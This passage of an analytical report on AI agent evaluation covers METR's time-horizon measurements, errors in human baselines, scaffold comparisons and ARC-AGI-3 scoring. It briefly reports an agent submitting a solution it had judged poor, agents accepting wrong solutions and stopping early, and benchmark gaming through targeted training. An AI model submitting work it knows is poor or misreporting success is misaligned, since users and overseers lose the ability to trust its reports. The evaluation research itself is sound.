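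The correction is largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. It is small for today's models and close to zero for the strongest. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability on a scale that does not use human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

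Their main warning is that the roughly straight relationship, which holds up to about a day of human work, may not continue for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again beyond that point, a small improvement in the models would look like a huge jump in the horizon, while if it rises more steeply, real progress would look like a slowdown. METR's November update extends the scale into this range, so its longest horizons need the same test.

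Human time is also more strongly related to difficulty for some kinds of work than for others. *BRIDGE* (2026) found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite other studies that found a weak relationship, including METR's work on understanding video. For tasks like those, a horizon in minutes would be a poor measure of what a model can do.

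The exact formula seems to matter less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a formula that assumes a constant failure rate, so that the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. Both gave similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

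The choice of formula strongly affects forecasts. Moss fitted four statistical models to the data from Time Horizon 1.1. All four described the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The doubling time summarizes past progress well, but extending it by several years requires a further argument.

### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact, although it comes from a few people at most, and sometimes from none. In late November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The confidence intervals of the horizons became 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

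The individual horizons were much less stable than the trend. If all the human times were off by as much as two workers typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 hours to about 28. The trend would stay the same because the error would affect all the models equally. For example, if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and the line on the logarithmic graph moves up without changing its slope.

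Discarding failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. But METR notes that its contractors come to each task with little background, so their times probably overstate what a professional would need for familiar work. The right correction depends on whom the agent is supposed to replace.

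An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the trend. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months. That is four doublings, one every four months. If the 16-hour tasks really take people only 8 hours, there were three doublings, one every 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible cause that the available data could not test: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger workers. This would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it was. The 26 estimated times among the long tasks could cause an error in either direction.

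### Which tasks, and how wide the intervals

Critics have also objected to METR's choice of tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) noted that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them, and shash42 suspected this was because AI companies were deliberately careful with cybersecurity skills at the time. Since the HCAST paper describes its tasks, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. The model would improve at that kind of task, but its higher horizon would be weak evidence of its ability on long tasks in general.

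METR largely concedes the point about selection. When it released Time Horizon 1.1, it wrote that the revision had shown how important it is to define which tasks a suite should represent, and that it had no rigid criteria for adding them. It adds that other kinds of tasks show similar exponential trends, though with very different horizons. A critic commenting at Transformer, a publication about AI policy, replies that those other benchmarks have the same faults, because many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them.

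The critic's objection is reasonable, because agreement between several measures means little if the same error affects them all. A constant error cannot produce a trend, but training aimed at benchmarks may well have increased from year to year, which could account for some of the growth. Tasks from problem families that nobody trained for would be better evidence than more benchmarks of the same type, which would not settle the question.

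METR has responded to the complaint about wide intervals by adding long tasks. On the original suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from less than two hours to more than 20, and a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* said there was too little data to draw reliable conclusions. With the larger suite, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR agrees that the intervals are still very wide.

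The interval around a model's horizon shows how much the estimate might change if METR started again with an entirely new set of tasks. Because two models face the same tasks, an unusually easy set would raise both their horizons, so a comparison between them can be more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest. For the same reason, the doubling time since 2023 has a fairly narrow interval of 107 to 161 days, even though the horizons used to estimate it are very uncertain.

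### What a suite adds to a showcase run

Because METR counts every run, one lucky success does not determine a system's result. Measuring tasks in human working time also lets the suite place very different systems on one scale. Almost no single task would usefully compare GPT-2 with Claude Opus 4.6, because GPT-2 fails nearly every task that takes a human more than a few seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at nearly every short task.

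A 12-hour horizon does not rule out success on much longer tasks. With the slope from the invented example, an agent with that horizon would still have about a 2% chance on a task of 480 hours, or 12 working weeks. Cotra points out that agents have written browsers and compilers that would take people weeks or months, which is more than a simple reading of their horizons would suggest. Such a showcase run can be one of these rare successes, or a job that suits agents unusually well, as the compiler did because it had large test suites and a reference compiler.

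A 50% success rate tends to reflect a mix of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, rather than a 50% chance on each task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, if the runs of each task were independent, with the probabilities from the fitted curve, all of a model's runs of a task should have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%. Trying again therefore helps less than one might expect. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would leave fewer than 2% of tasks unsolved, but GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

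The number also applies only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

A horizon measures a model together with its scaffold. When METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to the British government's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, which suggests that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and the prompts. Changing the scaffold had a small effect on the horizons compared with changing the tasks. METR has since also measured horizons under the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex.

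## Experiments that change or remove the scaffold

METR ran five models on the same tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect. This was a small factorial experiment, in which every model runs in every scaffold. Such experiments show how much the scaffold matters on average, and whether it matters more for some models than for others.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks twice, once in a minimal scaffold and once in a scaffold that the model's developer built for it. The table gives the number of tasks completed, using invented numbers.

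| | Minimal scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 2 |

The average scaffold effect is the mean of the two gains, (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 tasks, which is a poor guide to either model's gain. The interaction is the difference between the gains, 20 − 2 = 18 tasks. B leads by 10 tasks in the minimal scaffold, but adding the interaction puts A ahead by 8 in the developers' scaffolds (−10 + 18 = 8). If the interaction were zero, both models would gain equally and the ranking could not change.

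Someone buying a finished agent should prefer A, and someone who plans to use a plain loop should prefer B. The scores in the "developer's scaffold" column also come from two different programs, so A may gain more because it makes better use of a good scaffold, or because its developer built a better one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run A in B's scaffold and B in A's.

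### Budgets, repeated runs and paired tasks

A fair comparison gives every agent the same budget, but the type of budget can favour one scaffold. A scaffold that generates several candidate actions and picks one uses more tokens per action than a plain loop. With equal token budgets it takes fewer actions, and with equal time limits it may cost several times as much. Researchers have to choose the limit that matters for their purpose and report the quantities they didn't limit.

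Researchers also have to decide how to score unfinished runs. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, stopped any run that reached 20 minutes and scored whatever code the agent had written by then. Of the 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a correct solution. An earlier plan for the study would have counted all 81 as failures, which would have confused failing to finish on time with failing to solve the task.

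Arjmandi tested two models on 80 programming tasks, most from private codebases and the rest from recent programming contests. Each model ran each task twice in each of two scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and in deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in deepagents. Opus solved 48.8% of the tasks in the Claude Agent SDK and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in Codex and 54.4% in deepagents.

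Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how much such differences depend on the choice of tasks. They draw 80 tasks at random from the original 80, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. Each of GPT-5.5's two scores had an interval of about ±10 points. If the two scaffolds had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the interval for their difference would have been about ±15 points. Because both were tested on the same tasks, Arjmandi could subtract the results task by task, which narrowed the interval to about ±6 points.

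Comparing results task by task can also reveal effects that cancel out in the overall average. For Opus, Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse than deepagents on the 61 codebase tasks and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest tasks. Averaged over all 80 tasks, it did about 1.25 points worse. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. The 80 tasks also included all 24 on which the two companies' own agents had disagreed in a first round of 256, so they are not typical of the whole set.

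### Replacing the whole scaffold or one part

Swapping one complete scaffold for another shows which works better but not why, because scaffolds differ simultaneously in prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. A component ablation removes or changes only one part.

Wang and Huang (2026) did both with *Mingbird*, their scaffold for small models that run on a home computer. On tasks that require the agent to produce files, the small model gemma4:e2b scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds. When a model reports that it has finished, Mingbird runs six checks, such as whether the file exists. Turning off five of them lowered the score by 0.152 on 18 tasks that had not been used in the design (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Adding the same instruction to the task text did not close the gap, so the checks helped in a way that the instruction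 alone did not.

An ablation can also miss parts that matter. Wang and Huang wrote tasks meant to trigger individual mechanisms, but three of the mechanisms still never activated. Removing one of those three changes nothing on these tasks, although the mechanism might matter on others. An ablation can also miss redundant parts. If a notes file and an automatic summary can each keep an agent on track, removing either one doesn't hurt performance, and researchers have to remove both to find out that the agent needs one of them. Testing every combination of ten parts would take 1,024 versions of the scaffold, so researchers have to pick the combinations that seem likely to matter.

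How much a scaffold component helps also depends on the conditions. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a scaffold that shortens old tool output as the context fills up and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. With a context limit of 20,480 tokens, the agent fully solved 72 of 169 software problems, up from 43 without these changes. An agent with a larger limit might gain much less. Since Lewis made both changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

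### METR's test of commercial scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI built Claude Code and Codex for their own models and have put a lot of work into them. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds instead, so some readers suspect that its time horizons are too low. In February 2026, METR published a direct comparison of these scaffolds on its newer task suite.

Of METR's two usual scaffolds, ReAct is minimal and Triframe is more elaborate. Before each action in Triframe, one subagent gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but the model can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both commercial scaffolds have much more elaborate prompts, including instructions to keep to-do lists on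 long tasks.

METR had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and for GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, adding retries for requests that timed out and messages about the remaining token budget. Afterwards it read transcripts from tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR corrected those scores. It also checked all the runs for cheating.

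Neither Claude Code nor Codex detectably outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. Opus had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, about what we would expect if the two were equally good. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, which favors Triframe, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. These percentages measure confidence about which scaffold is ahead, not the size of the difference. Horizon estimates are uncertain enough that METR could have missed a moderate difference.

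Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. The commercial scaffolds might have needed more, so METR calculated how each agent would have scored with smaller budgets, counting any run still unfinished at that point as a failure. If the score levels off well before the limit, extra tokens would probably not help. The score of Opus in Claude Code did not clearly level off, so METR measured its horizon again with 32 million tokens and found that it barely changed.

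People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as a prompt against giving up early, could improve the results moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a related OpenAI model, might also work better in Codex than GPT-5 does, though METR doubts that it would more than double the horizon.

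Neither model ran in the other company's scaffold, so the test was not a full factorial experiment. In preliminary measurements, Opus did better in ReAct than in Triframe and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each commercial scaffold was compared with the better of METR's two for its model. Earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either. It therefore seems unlikely that results from METR's scaffolds greatly understate what these models can do on its tasks. But all four scaffolds in the test were competent, so it shows little about how the models would perform in a bad one.

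### Agents that stop too early

A scaffold can make a much larger difference when it affects how long the agent keeps working. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) gave agents working but inefficient programs and at least two hours to improve them. It compared three scaffolds on 25 of its 36 tasks, using four models: Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.5. Each agent made three runs per task. On tasks scored by speed, a score of 0.5 matches a human-written solution.

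Kimi averaged 0.21 in a lightweight scaffold called pi-mono and 0.64 in a modified version of mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 in pi-mono, the highest of the four models, but it scored slightly lower in mini-swe-agent than in the benchmark's default scaffold. Kimi came first in mini-swe-agent, so their order reversed, as in the two-by-two example.

One instruction may account for much of this. Models tended to submit their work too soon in the original mini-swe-agent, so Xu and colleagues wrote a new prompt telling them to keep optimising until they had used a meaningful part of their budget or matched the reference solution. Kimi's runs then cost $2.05 each on average, compared with $0.40 in pi-mono, so the model seems to have done far more work. Using the same prompt in all three scaffolds would show how much of the gain comes from telling the model to continue. If most of it does, Kimi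 was already able to do the work but stopped too early in pi-mono.

On longer tasks, one of the scaffold's main jobs is to keep the agent running. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, contains 134 tasks on which agents can work for at least 12 hours. Its standard setup includes a stop hook, which prevents the agent from ending a run early, and automatically resumes the run after a crash. On 14 of the tasks, the researchers tried adding one of two other mechanisms. In goal mode, the agent sets a goal at the start and marks it complete only after checking the result. In the Ralph loop, the scaffold repeatedly starts a new session on the same files, and the agent reads and updates a progress file.

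GPT-5.5 averaged 42.6 points out of 100 in the standard setup, 43.1 with goal mode and 43.4 with the Ralph loop, so the additions did little for it. GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6 in the same three setups. But two of the 14 tasks produced about four fifths of its gain from goal mode, and technical failures left some of its results with only one or two runs. The stop hook and the resume feature may matter much more, but every condition included them.

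In another *EdgeBench* experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 on 17 tasks after one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six two-hour runs that each started from nothing. The Ralph loop also starts new sessions, but it keeps the files and notes, and GPT-5.5's average score did not fall when it used the loop. Because the models and tasks differ, these results only hint that saved work matters more than the full conversation. The conversation has some value too, since Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher on 42 tasks after 12 hours with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000.

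### Different tools and failed runs

Starace (2026) also found large effects in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which tested preregistered hypotheses. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question. The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. The models ran in three scaffolds: ReAct; a planner-actor-rater scaffold, which has separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing; and a planner-then-executor scaffold, which writes a plan and carries it out in a fresh session.

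On the harder questions, Opus answered 56% correctly with the ReAct scaffold and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true within the Claude family on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap.

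The 28-point gap is hard to interpret, though, because a fault in Anthropic's service broke many of the Claude runs, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. The gap is 28 points if those runs are excluded and 14 points if they count as wrong answers. Excluding them avoids unfairly blaming the scaffold for the fault, but the fault occurred when a web-fetching tool returned an error, so the excluded runs may have been unusually hard ones.

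ReAct also had different tools. It had an interactive web browser instead of a search tool, and it lacked a text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared their tools, and in Starace's statistical model they improved Opus's results over ReAct by almost the same amount. Most of the gap is therefore between scaffolds with different tools, and the tools could explain as much of it as the planning does. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning to control costs, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

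Subtracting the worst score from the best also exaggerates small effects, because the result can never be negative. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 4 points, the best and worst will still differ by about 7 points on average. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap could easily be noise, but Opus's gap is too large.

### Similar scores at different costs

Scaffolds with similar scores can still differ in what they cost and how they fail. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds. Each agent had one attempt of up to 15 minutes at each of 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The confidence interval for that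 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points, so the experiment was too small to detect moderate effects reliably.

Token use per solved task differed far more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. Vats and Golev think this mainly reflects how much text each turn involves, but they say the scaffolds' different ways of counting tokens may contribute. That contribution could be large, because Goose's figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for an agent that has to reread its instructions and earlier work each time.

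The first version of Arjmandi's study contained a counting error of this kind. It applied one company's convention for cached text to every scaffold, which made deepagents look five to eight times as expensive as it was. After the correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold with Opus, and 1.2 times as much as Codex with GPT-5.5. The Opus figure is uncertain because some records are missing.

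Vats and Golev also classified the failures. Agents in OpenHands-SDK accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 runs, while agents in the other two scaffolds never did. This difference would matter to anyone relying on the agent's own report, even if the success rates were identical.

### Models and the scaffolds made for them

Developers may train a model to work in their own scaffold, which should make it do worse in others. *RIFT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this. Its agents had up to four hours to turn one photograph of a room into a 3D simulation with working doors and drawers. The scaffold comparison used 30 photographs and three simulators. Models ran in their developers' scaffolds, in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, here a minimal loop whose only tool is the command line. The table gives average scores out of 100.

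| Model | Own scaffold | Claude Code | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | (its own) | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.7 | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.6 | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 20.2 | 18.0 | 22.4 |

None of the three models that ran in several scaffolds did best in its own. Wu and colleagues conclude that Opus's lead comes mainly from the model. Opus led GPT-6 Astra by 12 points when both used Claude Code, but Claude Code is Opus's own scaffold. Their conclusion is probably right, but the best test of it would be to run Opus with only a command line, which they did not do.

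The amount of reasoning before each action affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the scaffold did. The model scored 36.4 at the medium reasoning setting and 48.9 at the highest. For DeepSeek, the scaffold had the larger effect. Experimenters need to hold the reasoning setting constant too, or a scaffold that happens to request more reasoning will look better designed than it is.

On long AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found small effects. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code ranked in the same order in Claude Code, in their developers' scaffolds and in OpenCode. Each model's best result from three runs changed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, but the average varied more. Kimi's average was 0.055 higher in its developer's scaffold than in Claude Code, but also 0.046 higher in OpenCode, which isn't specific to Kimi. Reporting only the best run would have hidden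 most of this difference.

### Why the results disagree

The next table shows these results on a common 100-point scale. A point does not mean the same thing in every row, because some benchmarks count solved tasks and others give partial credit.

| Study | Tasks | Time limit or typical run | Change in one model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 139 assistant questions | a few minutes | up to 28 |
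| Vats and Golev | 50 command-line tasks | 15 minutes | 2 to 8 |
| Arjmandi | 80 programming tasks | 20 minutes | about 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 25 optimisation tasks | 2 hours or more | up to 43 |
| Wu and colleagues | 30 photographs | 4 hours | 4 to 5 |
| *EdgeBench* | 14 mixed tasks | 12 hours | 1 to 6 |

Task length alone does not explain the pattern. Starace found a large effect in runs of about two minutes on the harder questions, while Wu and colleagues found small effects in runs of around two hours. Length probably matters indirectly, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to stop early, fill its context or run out of budget. If every scaffold in a comparison handles these problems, the choice between them may matter little even over many hours.

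The largest effects appear where at least one scaffold is poorly suited to the task or lacks something that the others have. In AutoLab, only one scaffold had the prompt against stopping early. In the GAIA study, the scaffolds had different tools. In Wang and Huang's comparison, the model never used a tool in 21 of 72 runs with a rival scaffold. These results show that a scaffold can prevent a model from using its abilities, but not that two good scaffolds will differ by nearly as much.

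Small effects also need careful interpretation. Vats and Golev's experiment could not reliably detect a difference of 8 points, and Arjmandi's near-zero average seems to combine two opposite effects. A poorly adapted commercial scaffold can also hide the original's advantage, as METR acknowledges about its own versions of Claude Code and Codex.

### The case for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless developers disclose the scaffold. They base this on their "binding constraint thesis", that among comparable frontier models, the scaffold often affects the score at least as much as the model does. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5's scores in two different scaffolds differed by about twice that. On another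 set of software tasks, replacing a specialised scaffold with a general one cut GPT-5's score from 46% to 12%.

They propose dividing the variance of the scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the interaction between them. In the two-by-two example, the models average 50 and 51, which gives a variance of 0.25. The scaffolds average 45 and 56, which gives 30.25, and the interaction adds 20.25. The model therefore accounts for less than 1% of the total. Adding a much weaker model C, which scores 10 in the minimal scaffold and 12 in its developer's, raises the model's share to 91%, even though the scores of A and B are unchanged.

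So the shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers include. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to comparable models, which excludes C. But choosing models for their similar scores ensures that they differ little, and including one poor scaffold makes scaffolds in general look important. The results so far are mixed. The scaffold changed the ranking in AutoLab but not in *Beyond Final Scores*. In RIFT the model mattered far more than the scaffold, but the models were too unequal to test the thesis.

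The argument for disclosing scaffolds holds even without the thesis, because a change of scaffold sometimes reverses a ranking and readers cannot tell from the scores alone when this has happened. Still, some comparisons are valid without disclosure. No model in RIFT moved by more than 6 points between scaffolds, so the scaffold is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's 36-point lead over GLM 5.3 Flash. But when scaffolds are undisclosed, a 3-point lead of one agent over another is very weak evidence about the models.

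When two models are tested in different scaffolds, publishing the scaffolds does not by itself make the scores comparable, because readers still cannot tell how much of one model's lead came from this difference. Publication mainly helps by letting other people rerun both models in both scaffolds. To do this, they need the prompts, the tools, the rules for shortening the context and for stopping, the budgets and the reasoning setting.

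Starace suggests testing the same model in just one other scaffold, which takes fewer runs. A large drop shows that the score depends on the scaffold. A similar score suggests that it doesn't, unless the developers tuned both scaffolds on the benchmark's own tasks.

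## Whether a tuned scaffold still helps on unseen tasks

A scaffold tuned on a benchmark's own tasks may not help on any others. Testing this requires running the scaffold unchanged on tasks its developers have never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games, makes this possible because only 25 of the games are public.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes the games and explains their design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last action. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine rules that the player has had to discover. The games contain no words, numbers or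 familiar symbols. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

Developers can study the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and run their agents on them as often as they like. ARC Prize takes its official model scores from hidden games, the Semi-Private set (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). A separate Kaggle competition also uses hidden games.

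To compare agents with people, ARC Prize had 458 members of the public play, with about ten trying each game. Let *h* be the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and *a* the number the agent needs. The agent's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

up to a maximum of 115%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median player gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can reason or run code for free. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline was originally the second-best player, but then one lucky early choice could decide the baseline for a level.

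An agent can complete fewer levels and still score higher, because the score also depends on how many actions it takes. In *Continual Harness*, Karten (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the public games in two scaffolds, Hermes and Continual Harness. With Hermes, the model completed 70 levels and scored 8.25%. With Continual Harness, it completed only 64 but scored 20.54%, because it averaged 1.5 times as many actions as the human baseline on those levels, compared with 15 times with Hermes.

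ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers beat each game. But in the published records for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

### One game at 97%, another at 0%

In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 played two ARC-AGI-3 games in a hand-built scaffold. It scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

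Opus scored 97.1% on the first game and 0% on the second. It could read the grid and send valid moves in the first game, so an inability to do either is unlikely to explain the 0%. Decent tools alone also seem unlikely to let Opus learn new games well, since whatever the scaffold contributed in the first game did not help in the second. The scores suggest that people had put their knowledge of the first game into the scaffold.

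Two games are not much evidence, though, because the second may have been harder. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the later model Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, a scaffold not built for these games. It scored 100% on three of the public games and 0% on another. A better version of the Duke test would use several games of each kind and also run the model on all of them in a minimal scaffold. If the model did equally well on both groups in the minimal scaffold, a difference in difficulty could not explain the result.

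### OpenAI's objection to the official scaffold

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later set a record of 7.8%, which still seemed low for a model that had finished much longer commercial games. ARC Prize's official scaffold contains no knowledge of any game, but in July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the difficulty to that scaffold.

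GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each action. The official scaffold discarded this reasoning after each action. The model's context still included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation and turned on compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. ChatGPT and Codex already use both settings. The model's score roughly tripled, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

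The announcement contains three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, from two different sets of games:

| Score | Games | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | hidden (Semi-Private) | official |
| 13.3% | public | official |
| 38.3% | public | OpenAI's, with both settings on |

OpenAI does not name the set behind the 7.8%, but it quotes that figure alongside GPT-5.5's official score of 0.4%, which ARC Prize identifies as a Semi-Private result. The tripling refers to the rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the same public games. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would suggest that the settings raised the score almost fivefold, but part of that difference comes from the choice of games.

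OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also tested them only on the public games. This second limitation matters less than it would for the Duke scaffold, because both settings already existed in OpenAI's products and contain nothing about how to play.

OpenAI's explanation also differs from an earlier one by ARC Prize, which reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It concluded that the models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Breakout. In one game, Opus cleared the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then applied a version of that theory to the second level and never recovered. A model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily make such mistakes, but so could a model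 that reasons badly. Separating these explanations required running the same model on the same games with its reasoning kept.

### Why ARC Prize wanted a minimal scaffold

ARC Prize uses a minimal scaffold mainly because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system for a particular task. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, argues that a generally intelligent system should handle a new task without task-specific help, since ordinary people can. A shared scaffold also lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

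The first argument is a good reason to exclude the Duke scaffold. It hardly applies to OpenAI's settings, because keeping a model's own reasoning adds no human knowledge of the games. The people who set the baseline could also remember their thinking from the previous move.

The argument for a shared scaffold is stronger, but identical conditions can still favour some models. Discarding private reasoning does more harm to a model trained to rely on that reasoning than to one that writes its plans in visible notes. ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself which notes to keep. That is reasonable to test, but it measures note-taking as well as the ability to learn games.

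### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

In September 2026, ARC Prize began to report results in two categories. Its Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations, much like OpenAI's version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores on the hidden Semi-Private games, by how much reasoning the model used:

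| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's headline compares the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the adapter added between 36 and 80 points. It was also cheaper, with the maximum-effort run costing about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

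With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. In the Standard scaffold it mattered a great deal, probably because the model had to work out the game again before each move. One exception is that Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it put more of its thinking into the visible notes when it could not reason privately, but ARC Prize doesn't explain this.

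These scores are better evidence for OpenAI's argument than OpenAI's own experiment was, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself on hidden games. It is hard to see how anyone could have tuned two general product features to those games without seeing them. The gain is also far larger than the typical difference between competent scaffolds on familiar tasks, probably because the Standard scaffold removes something the model was trained to use.

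The settings were only part of the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with the same two features, and that was on the public games. In the official scaffold, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the hidden games. Astra was therefore much better than Sol at these games with or without its earlier reasoning, and ARC Prize may have been partly right that older models reasoned poorly.

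With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once the models have worked out the rules. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

The newest results, which ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026, show the same gap for more than one company's models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores:

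| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
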